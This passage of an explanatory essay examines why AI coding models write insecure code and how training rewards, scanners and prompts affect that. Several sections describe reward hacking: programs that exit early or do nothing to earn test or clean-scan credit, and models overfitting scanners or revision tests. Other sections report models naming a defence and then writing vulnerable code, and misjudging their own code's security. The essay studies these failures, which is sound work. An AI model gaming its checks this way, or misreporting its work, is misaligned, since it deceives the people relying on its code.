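None of these percentages measures how often the code is both secure and working, and that rate can be very different. *PurpCode* (2025) reports that a training method other than its own raised scores on two security tests but made the model 2.4 times worse on a test that also requires the code to work. The paper's own security-focused training improved its model at each stage.

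### Before and after preference training

Fine-tuning is only the first step of RLHF. The obvious way to test the later steps is to give a model the same code-security test before and after it learns from general human preferences. No published study seems to have done this, so the predictions in the third column of the table are still untested.

The nearest experiments used preferences that were themselves about security. In *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, the researchers used their pairs both for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They also devised a variant that applies the preference only to the tokens in which the two programs differ. The percentages of insecure programs on one test were as follows:

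| Model | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | DPO-like variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 56.0 | 29.3 | 27.5 | 20.9 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 55.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 15.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 14.7 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 56.3 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 11.4 |

Ordinary DPO added almost nothing to what the demonstrations had achieved, even though the secure program was the preferred one in every comparison. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports a similar result on a different test. Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of secure programs from 70–75% to 84–90%, and after DPO the share was 85–91%.

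The variant's developers attribute the problem to dilution. The secure and insecure versions of a program are nearly identical, so a preference spread over the whole text gives little information about the few tokens that matter. ChatGPT's raters also ranked whole answers. Even if they had always preferred the secure program, reinforcement learning might have been slow to isolate those tokens, although PPO with a reward model works differently from DPO and could have done better.

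*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested versions of the open model Olmo 3 from successive stages of training for unsafe answers, though not for insecure code. On one test, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time and the final instruction-following version 3.9%. But the rate rose during DPO, and the final version still gave unsafe answers more often than the version produced by supervised fine-tuning. If code security behaved the same way, comparing only the first and last versions would miss the damage done in between. Because the Olmo versions are public, researchers could run a code-security test on each one without training anything.

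Comparisons between different finished models are weak evidence of which part of training causes the flaws. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) reports that, on ordinary coding tasks, vulnerability rates were 4.4% to 4.7% for three base models and 3.7% for an instruction-tuned one. The gap is within the margin of error, and the tuned model is not a later version of any of the three. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) found GPT-4o more prone to vulnerabilities than GPT-3.5-turbo, but warns that pretraining data and instruction tuning both changed between the two.

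### Fine-tuning that made code less secure

In the experiment by He and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning was harmless or slightly helpful. But *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, found that versions of Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote vulnerable code more often after being fine-tuned on text that contained no code. Their programs still worked as well as before or better.

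Hazardous text, which included hostile and offensive language, raised the number of vulnerabilities by 34%, enough to raise a rate of 30% to 40%. Benign text also increased vulnerabilities, but by less than half as much. Nobody reading such conversations for quality would have seen a security problem, because they contained no code.

This is the best evidence that later training can do more than leave inherited flaws in place. It also means that InstructGPT's data could have affected the model's code even though little of that data was code. But it does not show that ChatGPT's conversations made its code worse. The general models that He and colleagues tuned on chatbot conversations became slightly more secure, and those conversations resemble ChatGPT's training data more closely than hazardous text does.

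### Knowing the secure version

One way to tell which stage of training caused a flaw is to ask the model for a secure version. If it can write one, it learned how in pretraining, and later training failed to make secure code the default. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, asking for secure code reduced the number of flawed answers from 76 to 56 out of 80, so by this test about a quarter of the failures came from later training. In *Broken by Default* (2026), adding general security instructions lowered the average vulnerability rate of five models only from 64.8% to 60.8%. Memory allocation errors hardly changed, which the study attributes to habits from the training data, though it did not test that explanation.

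However, a model that fails to write secure code when asked may still have the knowledge to do so, because a prompt is a weak way to change a habit. Jingxuan He and colleagues also found that asking for security in the prompt did not help much, but training the same kind of model on 1,268 examples made its code secure about 90% of the time for the flaws those examples covered.

### Two causes of the same flaw

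In the SafeCoder experiment, 41% of the base models' programs were insecure on average, compared with 35% after ordinary fine-tuning and 9% after fine-tuning that included security examples. The base models already produced insecure code, so fine-tuning did not create most of the flaws. But a small set of security examples could have removed most of those that remained after ordinary fine-tuning. The flaws can't be divided into a percentage due to pretraining and a percentage due to the missing examples, because both can contribute to the same flaw.

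The most likely explanation for ChatGPT's flaws in 2022 is similarly that it learned insecure habits from public code and that its training conversations did little to correct them. The claim that those conversations caused the flaws is fair if it means that better conversations would have prevented many of them. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that they taught ChatGPT to write insecure code, and it cannot rule out that reinforcement learning made some habits worse. The models that He and colleagues tested were far smaller than GPT-3 and were not trained with reinforcement learning.

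The explanation is even weaker for current models. Their developers train them on different conversations and often reward them for code that passes tests, so a vulnerability in a program written in 2026 is not evidence of what OpenAI's raters noticed or missed in 2022.

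## Training with tests and security scanners as the reward

Besides adding security examples for a model to imitate, developers can change what reinforcement learning rewards. They can run each program and score the result instead of predicting what raters would think of it. This score is called a verifiable reward. The rest of InstructGPT's training procedure can stay the same.

### Scoring a program by running it

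*Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes code for a minimal reward of this kind. The code saves the model's program and a set of tests in a temporary directory, runs the tests for up to three seconds, and returns 1 if they all pass or 0 if any test fails or time runs out. According to the text, a real training system needs stronger isolation, with limits on resources and network access, because it runs code that nobody has read.

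A program that returns wrong results fails a test that checks those results, even if its code is tidy. Rewarding a model for passing thorough tests can therefore make its code correct more often, as it did in the control experiment by Wen and colleagues.

Two documents from 2025, OpenAI's account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update and the work by Trębacz and colleagues, show that OpenAI uses automatic checks alongside human feedback. Neither gives the weight of each signal or the share of coding tasks that come with tests, and neither describes a reward for code that resists attacks. Both predate OpenAI's 2026 models, so they can't show how much human preference still shapes the code that current models write.

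### Secure and vulnerable programs with the same score

On ordinary tests, the flawed /safedir function with `startswith` and the repaired one with `realpath` both earn a reward of 1. Suppose 20% of a model's answers to such requests are secure and working, 50% work but are vulnerable, and 30% are broken. If training eliminates the broken programs, the secure and vulnerable ones keep their ratio of 2 to 5, because they earn the same reward. The secure-and-working rate rises from 20% to 29% although the model has learned nothing about security, and 71% of its working programs are vulnerable both before and after training.

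Rewarding a model for passing tests can even make its code slightly less secure. If extra checks sometimes break a program, the model is more likely to earn the reward by leaving them out.

Some current agents write code that usually works but is often insecure. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 on the SusVibes tasks in OpenCode, an open-source agent, for their paper *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. It produced working code for 93.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 28.5%, so about 69% of the working code was vulnerable.

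*SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared how GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model Qwen 3.5 35B approached the tasks for which both wrote working code. Qwen, whose code was less secure, was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the hidden security requirement, and it tended to stop once the functional tests passed. One would expect this behavior from a model rewarded only for working code. But the models differ in many other ways, and Wang and colleagues did not trace the behavior to training.

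A model can also earn the reward without doing the task, which is known as test gaming. The minimal reward is 1 whenever the process exits successfully, so a program that ends the process early with a success code could earn it without solving anything. Other cases are harder to rule out, because tests check only part of the intended behaviour and may be wrong.

Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini revise its programs over five rounds to pass security tests for which a model had written both the attacks and the expected results. The share of programs that passed rose by 11.8 percentage points. But the share that passed both the functional and security tests in a separate set, which GPT-5.4-mini never saw, fell by 1.7 points, or about two tasks out of 119. The programs had adapted to the tests used for revision without getting better. The experiment didn't train the model, but using the same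 tests as a training reward could have a similar effect.

### A program that does nothing

An obvious remedy is to add a security term to the reward:

R = αF + βS

F is the share of functional tests that the program passes, and S is 1 if a security scanner reports nothing and 0 if it reports a problem. In this invented example, α is 0.6 and β is 0.4. A program that does nothing gets an S of 1, because the scanner finds nothing to report. In the last column, a clean scan therefore counts only to the extent that the program passes the functional tests.

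| Program | F | S | αF + βS | αF + βFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound check with `realpath` | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prefix check that the scanner misses | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Passes half the tests, clean scan | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Works without any check, scanner warns | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Passes half the tests, scanner warns | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With the summed reward, doing nothing can earn more than writing a program that half works. Suppose a share p of the model's real attempts work, the others pass no tests, and the scanner flags 30% of all attempts. The average reward for trying is then 0.6p + 0.4 × 0.7. Doing nothing earns 0.4, which is more whenever p is below 20%, so the model would learn to stop attempting the hardest tasks.

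Gating ranks the empty program last and the working program with no check above the half-working one with a clean scan. A developer who prefers a broken program to a vulnerable one could use a stricter gate that gives no reward unless the program passes everything, but then the model would seldom receive any reward at first. Neither formula distinguishes the sound check from the prefix check, because S already includes the scanner's mistake.

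Wang and colleagues use a stepped version of the gate. A change that passes only the functional tests earns a reward of 0.5, one that also passes the security tests earns 1, and one that fails both sets earns −0.5. They train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO that has no value function. The model attempts each task eight times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

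Training therefore makes vulnerable code less likely only if the group's average reward is above 0.5. If four attempts work but are vulnerable and four fail, the average is 0 and the vulnerable ones get an advantage of +1, so training reinforces them. If one attempt is secure and seven are vulnerable, the average is 0.56 and the vulnerable ones get an advantage of −0.38. This fits Wang and colleagues' advice to use the method only on a model that already succeeds fairly often. For weaker models, they recommend training the model to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself that is given a hint about the vulnerability.

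*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) illustrates how an untested security term can look like a success. Sijwali and Saha trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the plain sum, using the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4, with Bandit as the scanner. They evaluated each version on 20 programming-contest problems, and Bandit reported no issues in any program.

| Version | Valid Python | Passed at least one test | Clean scan | Mean reward |
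|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| PPO, simple | 15% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |
| PPO, continued | 60% | 5% | 100% | 0.41 |

A program that fails every test and triggers no warning earns a reward of exactly 0.40. Bandit can't analyse invalid Python, so many of the clean scans are meaningless. In the simple PPO version, 85% of the programs were invalid, yet the mean reward was no lower. Sijwali and Saha designed F to give partial credit for valid syntax, but the reported means are too low to include that credit. They acknowledge that the security term did not distinguish between the versions, call the evaluation a pilot, and plan to use several hundred problems and more scanners. Contest problems also offer few chances to write a vulnerability, since most programs only read and print numbers.

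### SecCoderX and its learned scanner

Conventional scanners also have practical drawbacks in training. They are slow, and many need code that compiles, whereas a model in training produces thousands of separate functions. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to detect vulnerabilities instead. They call the whole system SecCoderX.

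Its programming tasks come from collections of real vulnerabilities. Given a piece of vulnerable code, Gemini 2.5 Pro describes several projects that might contain a similar flaw, then writes a task for each that is likely to lead to the same weakness without naming it. One task printed in the paper, derived from C code that mishandled symbolic links, asks for a Python function that creates a directory and keeps the user's path inside a workspace, which is nearly the /safedir problem. The set has about 24,000 tasks, covering 24 types of weakness and five languages.

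The vulnerability reward model started as Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 wrote explanations for about 37,000 labelled programs. Each explanation described the code, listed the weaknesses it might have and examined them one by one. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on these explanations and verdicts, then trained it with GRPO on more labelled programs, giving a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one. When the model later scores code, it also receives the type of weakness that the task was meant to provoke, so it can check for that type specifically.

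Across four test collections, SecCoderX's finished reward model caught 81% of the vulnerable programs, and 59% of its warnings were right. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 67.9, slightly above GPT-4.1's 66.3. If half the test programs are vulnerable, as in collections of programs before and after a fix, a model that labeled every program vulnerable would score 66.7, almost as high. On the same assumption, the reward model wrongly flagged about 56% of the secure programs.

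There is also a printed example in which the reward model correctly labels a C++ function as vulnerable, but its explanation is wrong. According to the explanation, the function writes to memory before checking a batch number, but the code does the check first. The check rejects numbers that are too large but not negative ones, which is probably the real flaw. The last stage of training rewarded only the verdict, so it did nothing to discourage a false explanation that led to a correct verdict.

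Wu and colleagues considered it too expensive to write thorough tests for so many different tasks. To preserve function, they instead reward a program for resembling the one that the model wrote for the same task before this training. The complete reward is

r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul × r_len × (1 + r_ast)

The formatting term r_fmt is 1 if the answer is in a code block, and r_vul is 2 if the reward model finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The length term r_len is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 beyond those limits. The similarity term r_ast runs from 0 to 1 and compares the structure of the two programs while ignoring names. Here are some invented answers, all correctly formatted:

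| Answer | r_vul | r_len | r_ast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, similar length | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| Vulnerable original | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Secure, 40% shorter | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Empty | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Secure, 60% longer | 2 | −2 | 0.8 | −6.2 |

The multiplication stops the empty program from being rewarded for its clean verdict. But the formula also penalizes a secure program that is much shorter or longer than the original, even if it works perfectly. The long program in the last row scores lower than the empty one, and would score even lower if it were more similar to the original. Wu and colleagues chose the length limits because most security fixes add a few lines, as the repair to the /safedir function does. This is less likely to hold when the best fix is a different design.

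Code that resembles the original can also keep its mistakes. One published task asks for a C function that appends a slash to a string unless the string exceeds a size limit. After training, the model's code computes the string's length once and uses it for copying, instead of calling `strcpy` and `strcat`, which copy until the string ends. The old version allocated enough memory, so it could overflow only if something lengthened the string between allocation and copying. The request was arguably to reject only strings longer than the limit, but both versions also reject a string exactly at the limit, which a functional test could have caught.

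Training runs online, meaning that each batch of programs comes from the current version of the model. The model writes ten programs for each task, the reward formula scores them, and GRPO adjusts the model before the next batch. The reward therefore applies to mistakes the model starts making during training as well as to its old ones. The researchers made five passes through the tasks.

They compared SecCoderX with SafeCoder and with ProSec, which trains on synthetic pairs of preferred and rejected programs. The figures below are averages across three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and two benchmarks. The last column is the average function score over all tasks, counting insecure programs as zero.

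| Method | Secure programs | Function score | Function score if secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 49.7 | 27.0 |
| ProSec | 46.0% | 27.1 | 15.1 |
| SafeCoder | 46.1% | 36.3 | 18.9 |
| SecCoderX | 52.8% | 49.7 | 29.9 |

SecCoderX improved security without reducing functionality, whereas the other two methods badly damaged functionality. Wu and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 10% on the combined measure, which is between 2.0 and 3.5 points for each model. Scale made a bigger difference. A similar 14-billion-parameter model without this training scored higher than the best SecCoderX model (41.8 compared with 35.8) because it wrote more working code.

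On one of the two benchmarks, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the code did its job. Wu and colleagues defend this by noting that both benchmarks rank the models similarly and that a manual check of 50 programs mostly agreed with Gemini. On the other benchmark, CWEval, which runs real tests, the combined score rose by 3.9 and 1.4 points for two models and fell by 0.9 for the third. The comparison with ProSec is also somewhat unfair for the largest Qwen model, because the researchers had to train it on data that ProSec's developers had made for CodeLlama.

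The vulnerability reward model produced most of the gain despite its many false alarms. When the researchers left its output out of the reward for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of secure programs dropped from 54.0% to 48.1%, close to the 47.6% before training. Leaving out the similarity term lowered the function score by 5.6 points but raised the combined score by 0.5.

### Preferring the tokens that matter

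SecCoderX needs a separate reward model and a constant supply of new attempts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither, because it trains the policy on a fixed set of comparisons. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, in which an answer's probability is proportional to π_SFT(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x)

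The policy's own probabilities can therefore stand in for a reward model. In the Bradley-Terry loss, only the difference between two rewards counts, and Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. With y_w as the preferred answer and y_l as the other, the loss is

loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(y_w | x) / π_SFT(y_w | x)] − β ln[π(y_l | x) / π_SFT(y_l | x)] )

Suppose β is 0.5 and the supervised model gives a secure program a probability of 0.3 and a vulnerable one 0.7. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the loss falls to 0.43.

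The loss compares entire programs, so training can lower it without changing the model's choice at the point where they differ. Suppose two programs are identical except that the preferred one calls `realpath` and the other calls `abspath`. Tripling the probability of `realpath` from 0.1 to 0.3 improves the comparison by ln 3, or about 1.1. Making the remaining lines a third as likely after `abspath` improves it by the same amount, but leaves the model just as likely to choose `abspath`.

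The DPO-like variant in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, called localized preference optimization, is designed to prevent this. It applies the preference only to the tokens in which the two programs differ, which a standard text-comparison tool marks. For each program, let L be the sum of the log-probabilities of its marked tokens and n its total length. Then

loss = −ln σ( β(L_w/n_w − L_l/n_l) − γ ) − α × (log-probabilities of the secure program's other tokens)

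The constant γ sets a clear margin in favour of the secure program. The α term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the unmarked tokens, which keeps the rest of the code sensible. Unlike DPO, the method doesn't compare the policy with the supervised model.

The researchers removed one part of the method at a time, using StarCoder2-7B as the model. The first column of results is the share of programs that were insecure on a security test, and the second is the share of ordinary programming problems solved on the first attempt.

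| Version | Insecure | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| Full method | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Preference over all tokens | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Without the α term | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| Without security explanations | 12.2% | 18.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from confining the preference to the marked tokens, because without this the model's code was no more secure than after ordinary fine-tuning. Without the α term, the code looked even more secure but was worse overall. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* reports that such training can produce incoherent programs that don't parse, which an analyser may count as secure, just as it can an empty program.

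The full method produced the lowest share of insecure programs in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test. On the hardest test, taken from the Copilot study, 60% to 75% of the programs the method produced were still insecure, compared with 95% to 100% for the base models.

These reductions are much larger than SecCoderX's, but the tests are different and probably more favourable. GPT-4o corrected the training examples with help from CodeQL and Bandit, and the same two tools then graded the trained models, so a model can do well by learning what the tools accept. The security tests also didn't check whether the programs worked.

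The training pairs also seem to include changes unrelated to the security flaw, since the marked tokens make up 26% of the average secure program. In one printed pair, the secure version removes an outdated encryption protocol but also adds a time limit and error handling. The insecure version passes an argument that the Python library doesn't accept, so it would crash before connecting. Training on this pair therefore partly teaches the model to prefer code that runs.

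### Scanners that miss flaws and raise false alarms

A scanner's mistakes weaken the reward in the same way as raters' mistakes, because the incentive to write secure code depends on how much more often the scanner flags vulnerable code than secure code. Le and colleagues tested CodeQL on labeled programs from CWEval, and it flagged 34% of the vulnerable ones and 18% of the secure ones. With the security weight β at 0.4, a secure program would earn on average only 0.4 × (0.34 − 0.18) ≈ 0.06 more than a vulnerable one. With the functional weight α at 0.6, a model could gain about as much by passing another 10% of the functional tests.

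The mistakes also follow patterns that a model can learn. If a scanner always accepts a prefix check, the model earns full credit for writing one. If the scanner flags every use of a risky function, the model learns to avoid that function even where it is needed.

Le and colleagues base the verdict on attacks instead. In their system, FALCON, one model writes scripts that attack the program. Fixed rules then examine a record of each run for signs of a successful attack. On the CWEval programs, these rules recognized 97% of the vulnerable cases and raised false alarms on 2% of the secure ones. The researchers then trained two models with different security rewards, each of which made up half the total reward. The other half was the share of functional tests passed. These are the secure-and-working rates on tests that played no part in training:

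| Security reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| Learned reward model | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| Analyser and learned model | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| Attacks | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| Attacks and analyser | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Attacks and learned model | 52.0% | 77.3% |

In the smaller model, the training reward from the analyser or the learned model kept rising while the share of its code that was both secure and working eventually fell. This looks like the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Combining the two rewards didn't help, but adding attacks to either one did.

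FALCON also has the additive form's weakness, because it gives full security credit to any program against which no attack succeeds, including an empty one. Le and colleagues accepted this to avoid punishing correct code, and their results suggest it did little harm in this case. They acknowledge that FALCON can find only the vulnerabilities its attacks test for, and that a model may learn to resist only those attacks if the same scripts are reused throughout training. They propose writing new attacks as training proceeds.

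A reward based on a single function cannot detect some flaws. For example, a function that deletes a customer's record may be sound in itself but still dangerous because nothing checks the user's permission before calling it. SecCoderX's reward model is given only the code in the answer. Wang and colleagues train on whole projects and new web applications with working security tests, which can expose a missing permission check if someone has written a test for it. But these tasks take a lot of work to build. Wang and colleagues' two training collections contain 760 tasks in total, compared with SecCoderX's 24,000.

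Training for security can also reduce general coding ability. SafeCoder lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a standard set of programming problems from 79.9% to 62.1%. Wang and colleagues' hint-based method produced fewer working solutions than the fine-tuned model it started from. They attribute this to hints that drew too much attention to security.

The loss is not inevitable, since every model that Wang and colleagues trained did better than the original on SWE-bench Verified, a test of general software repairs, by up to 4.1 points. SecCoderX raised the Qwen model's first-attempt score from 79.9% to 82.7% but lowered its score with ten attempts per problem from 92.7% to 90.9%, so the trained model may be trying a narrower range of solutions.

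## Asking for secure code and reviewing the result

Users can change the prompt and check the answer, though they can't change what the model's training rewarded. Asking for secure code helps most when the request names the attack to guard against, but the people who most need the help are the least likely to know which attack to name.

### Twenty-one programs from the first ChatGPT

In *How Secure is Code Generated by ChatGPT?* (2023), Khoury, Avila and colleagues had an early version of ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, write 21 small programs in C, C++, Python, HTML and Java. Each task carried the risk of a particular flaw, such as SQL injection in a program that uses a database. Some prompts mentioned that the code would handle something sensitive, but none asked for secure code, because the researchers wanted to imitate a novice who doesn't know what to ask for.

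Five of the 21 programs were secure at the first attempt. For the others, the researchers usually found an input that triggered the flaw, told ChatGPT that the code behaved unexpectedly and asked why. Sometimes they asked directly about a type of weakness. They then requested a more secure version, and by their count ChatGPT fixed seven of the remaining 16 programs. (Their table is not quite consistent about the seventh, which it lists against a password generator already marked as secure.)

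"Secure" means only that the program avoided the flaw its task was meant to provoke. That same password generator, written in Java, passed because it avoided the intended flaw, a predictable source of random numbers. But its passwords were ten digits long, which allows only 10¹⁰ possibilities. An attacker who could try a billion a second would get through them all in ten seconds. The code was good when the researchers asked for a strong password with at least 80 bits of entropy, or about 10²⁴ possibilities, but a novice would be unlikely to phrase the request that way.

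Khoury and colleagues picked tasks that invite flaws, so five out of 21 is not an estimate for everyday code. They also note that ChatGPT's answers depended on earlier parts of the conversation, and that a much improved version was already available when they published.

### Explaining a flaw and writing it anyway

One of the programs was a C++ file server that should share only the files in a public folder. ChatGPT's version didn't check the requested path. When the researchers showed it a malicious request, ChatGPT correctly identified path traversal and explained how to prevent it. Its revised program added two checks: that the request contained only letters and digits, and that the path contained the path of the shared folder. Khoury and colleagues judged both easy to get around. A strict version of the first would also refuse notes.txt because of the dot, so somebody would soon relax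 it. The second would accept /public/../etc/passwd because it contains "/public".

Another program stored usernames and plain-text passwords in a database. When the researchers asked whether this followed good security practice, ChatGPT answered that it did not. It then wrote a version that used Bcrypt, a standard method of scrambling passwords so that an attacker can't easily recover them. The researchers counted the new version as a successful fix, although it still appeared vulnerable to SQL injection.

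The two prompts make different text probable. A request for a login function resembles the start of many tutorials, some of which store passwords carelessly, while a question about good practice resembles the start of a page of security advice. This is a plainer account than Khoury and colleagues' statement that ChatGPT "knowingly" produced vulnerable code. ChatGPT also repeatedly advised the researchers to avoid trouble by "not feeding an invalid input" to its programs, which doesn't protect against an attacker who does so on purpose.

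Nor were its explanations always right. In four cases ChatGPT misjudged its own code:

| Program | ChatGPT's judgement | The researchers' finding |
|---|---|---|
| Searches a password for the username | Running time grows with the square of the input's length | It can grow exponentially, so an attacker can stall the program |
| Receives a calendar entry over a network | Nobody can create an entry with an impossible date | The checks it suggested would not stop 31 February |
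| Processes the files in a zip archive | Secure | Malicious archives can exploit it in two ways |
| Removes backslashes from text | An attacker can slow it down | Running time grows only in proportion to length, so it is probably safe |

ChatGPT gave a better answer for the password search and the zip archive once the researchers named the attack. But naming an attack produced a false alarm for the backslash program, so a yes from the model isn't conclusive. Suppose a model is asked whether programs are vulnerable to a particular attack, and it says yes for 95% of vulnerable programs and 60% of secure ones. If half of all programs are vulnerable, a yes raises the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 61%. An input that makes the program misbehave is much better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how someone phrased the question.

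### The same gap in the models of 2026

In July 2026, Ilya Kabanov tested four much stronger models for a study titled *Capability Without Security*. IT Ops Query's *Ex-Google indie researcher analyzes AI code security gaps* describes him as an MIT research affiliate and former senior manager of cloud AI safety and security at Google. Checkmarx, which sells security tools for software developers, commissioned and funded the study. The company states on its page for the report that Kabanov's organization, The Weather Report, kept full control over the design, analysis and conclusions.

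Kabanov ran GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash) on 200 tasks from SusVibes, the benchmark in which agents rebuild features that once contained a vulnerability. The models wrote working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks. According to Express Computer, which gives the fullest press account, the rates for secure and working code were as follows:

| Instructions | Secure and working |
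|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 24–36% |
| With a reminder to follow good security practice | 1 to 8 points more |
| List the threats before writing code | 43–49% |
| List the threats, write the code, then review its security | 47–56% |

Checkmarx's page describes the 24% to 36% as a share of the working code, but the press accounts describe it as a share of all solutions, which matches how Zhao and colleagues defined the measure. The difference is small because nearly all the code worked.

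In several cases that Kabanov audited, a model identified the exact defence the task required in its planning notes, then wrote the vulnerable version. The file server example was similar, except that the explanation came after the code. The pattern held even for flaws that had been public well before the models were trained. Models that were better at programming did not reliably write safer code, and in one of his tests, the model that wrote the most correct code came last for security. Veracode's results were similar. The Russian-language article *ИИ-код почти всегда работает, но безопасным оказывается лишь в 56% случаев* (2026) reports that models specialized for programming passed 51% of Veracode's security tests, while general models passed 52%.

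Checkmarx benefits from the finding that models can't secure their own code, but its result isn't an outlier. Le and colleagues got 28.5% for GPT-5.4 on SusVibes tasks, which is within Kabanov's range. A scoring flaw might have made some SusVibes results too favourable. Endor Labs' *Recall not reasoning* describes a task where the scoring program allowed up to three failed tests, regardless of which ones. One solution failed two, including the only security test, and still counted as secure. The benchmark's developers have since released a strengthened set of tasks.

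Express Computer's claim that the secure-and-working rate has "stayed flat" is harder to accept. It may be true of the two generations Kabanov compared, but the models Zhao and colleagues tested in 2025 scored between 5% and 13%.

The two extra steps used four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. At the middle of each range, 100 tasks would yield about 51 secure and working solutions instead of 30, but would use as much additional computing as 350 plain attempts. Each additional good solution therefore takes about as much computing as 17 plain attempts, which is worthwhile for a payment system but wasteful for a script that nobody else will run.

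### Reasoning and reminders

Kabanov also had the models reason harder about each task. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that this did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions. That seems to contradict the Veracode executive who, in TechRadar, credited reasoning for the lead of OpenAI's GPT-5 models over GPT-5-chat.

Veracode compared models that reason with models that don't, which can also differ in many other parts of their training, while Kabanov increased the reasoning effort of models that already reasoned. Some reasoning could help even if more of it adds nothing.

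The tasks differ as well. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes tasks in which the model completes a single function, so the place where the flaw could occur is already in its context. In a SusVibes task, the relevant facts may be in another file, which the model has to find no matter how long it thinks.

Veracode's security score also doesn't measure whether the code works. Suppose a model solves 180 of 200 tasks, 60 of them securely, and extra reasoning cuts the working solutions to 90. If 30 of those are secure, the secure share of working code hasn't changed, but the share of all tasks with secure, working solutions has fallen from 30% to 15%. If all 60 secure solutions remain, that 30% doesn't change, but the secure share of working code doubles to 67%. "Did not improve security" could describe either outcome. Users can reasonably conclude that a reasoning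 model may be a good choice, but that its highest effort setting does not replace a list of threats.

A general reminder to write secure code has a similar hidden drawback. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 48 tasks, in five separate sessions per task. One prompt asked the agent to verify that its code worked. The other asked for code that was both functional and secure, without naming any weakness.

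| | Works | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to verify function | 94.2% | 87.1% | 86.7% |
| Asked for function and security | 88.8% | 91.2% | 87.9% |

Over the 240 attempts, the security prompt led to 10 more secure programs, 13 fewer working ones, and 3 more that were both secure and working. These rates are far higher than Kabanov's, so the tasks were probably much easier, but both studies found a small gain from a general reminder.

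Trying again didn't help much either. With the first prompt, at least one of the five sessions produced secure and working code for 87.5% of the tasks, compared with 86.7% for a single session. The agent failed on the same six tasks in all five sessions. Someone who regenerates a flawed answer will therefore often get new code with the same flaw. The paper's own system, SecGent, reached 93.3% in a single session with the same model.

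### Users who trusted the assistant

All these experiments leave out the person who decides whether to use the code. Perry and colleagues studied that person in 2022, with an assistant that ran on Codex, not ChatGPT. They randomly gave some participants access to it and asked everyone to solve the same problems within two hours. Both groups could search the web. The researchers dropped one task because its wording was too vague and graded five. These are the shares of answers they rated secure, including some that didn't work:

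| Task | With assistant (33 people) | Without (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open a file in /safedir (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

Perry and colleagues conclude that participants with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code. In their regression, which adjusts for experience and security training, the odds of a secure answer with the assistant were about half the odds without it, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The direction was the same in four of the five tasks, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

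On every task, participants with the assistant also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the other group did. On the encryption task, those who wrote insecure code with the assistant rated their code's security 3.5 on average, compared with 2.0 for those who wrote insecure code on their own. On the /safedir task, participants with insecure answers trusted the assistant more, giving it an average trust rating of 4.0, compared with 1.5 from those with secure answers, although only four people were in the second group. One participant, unsure about a detail of the signing key, said "I'll trust my AI for now" and planned to test it later.

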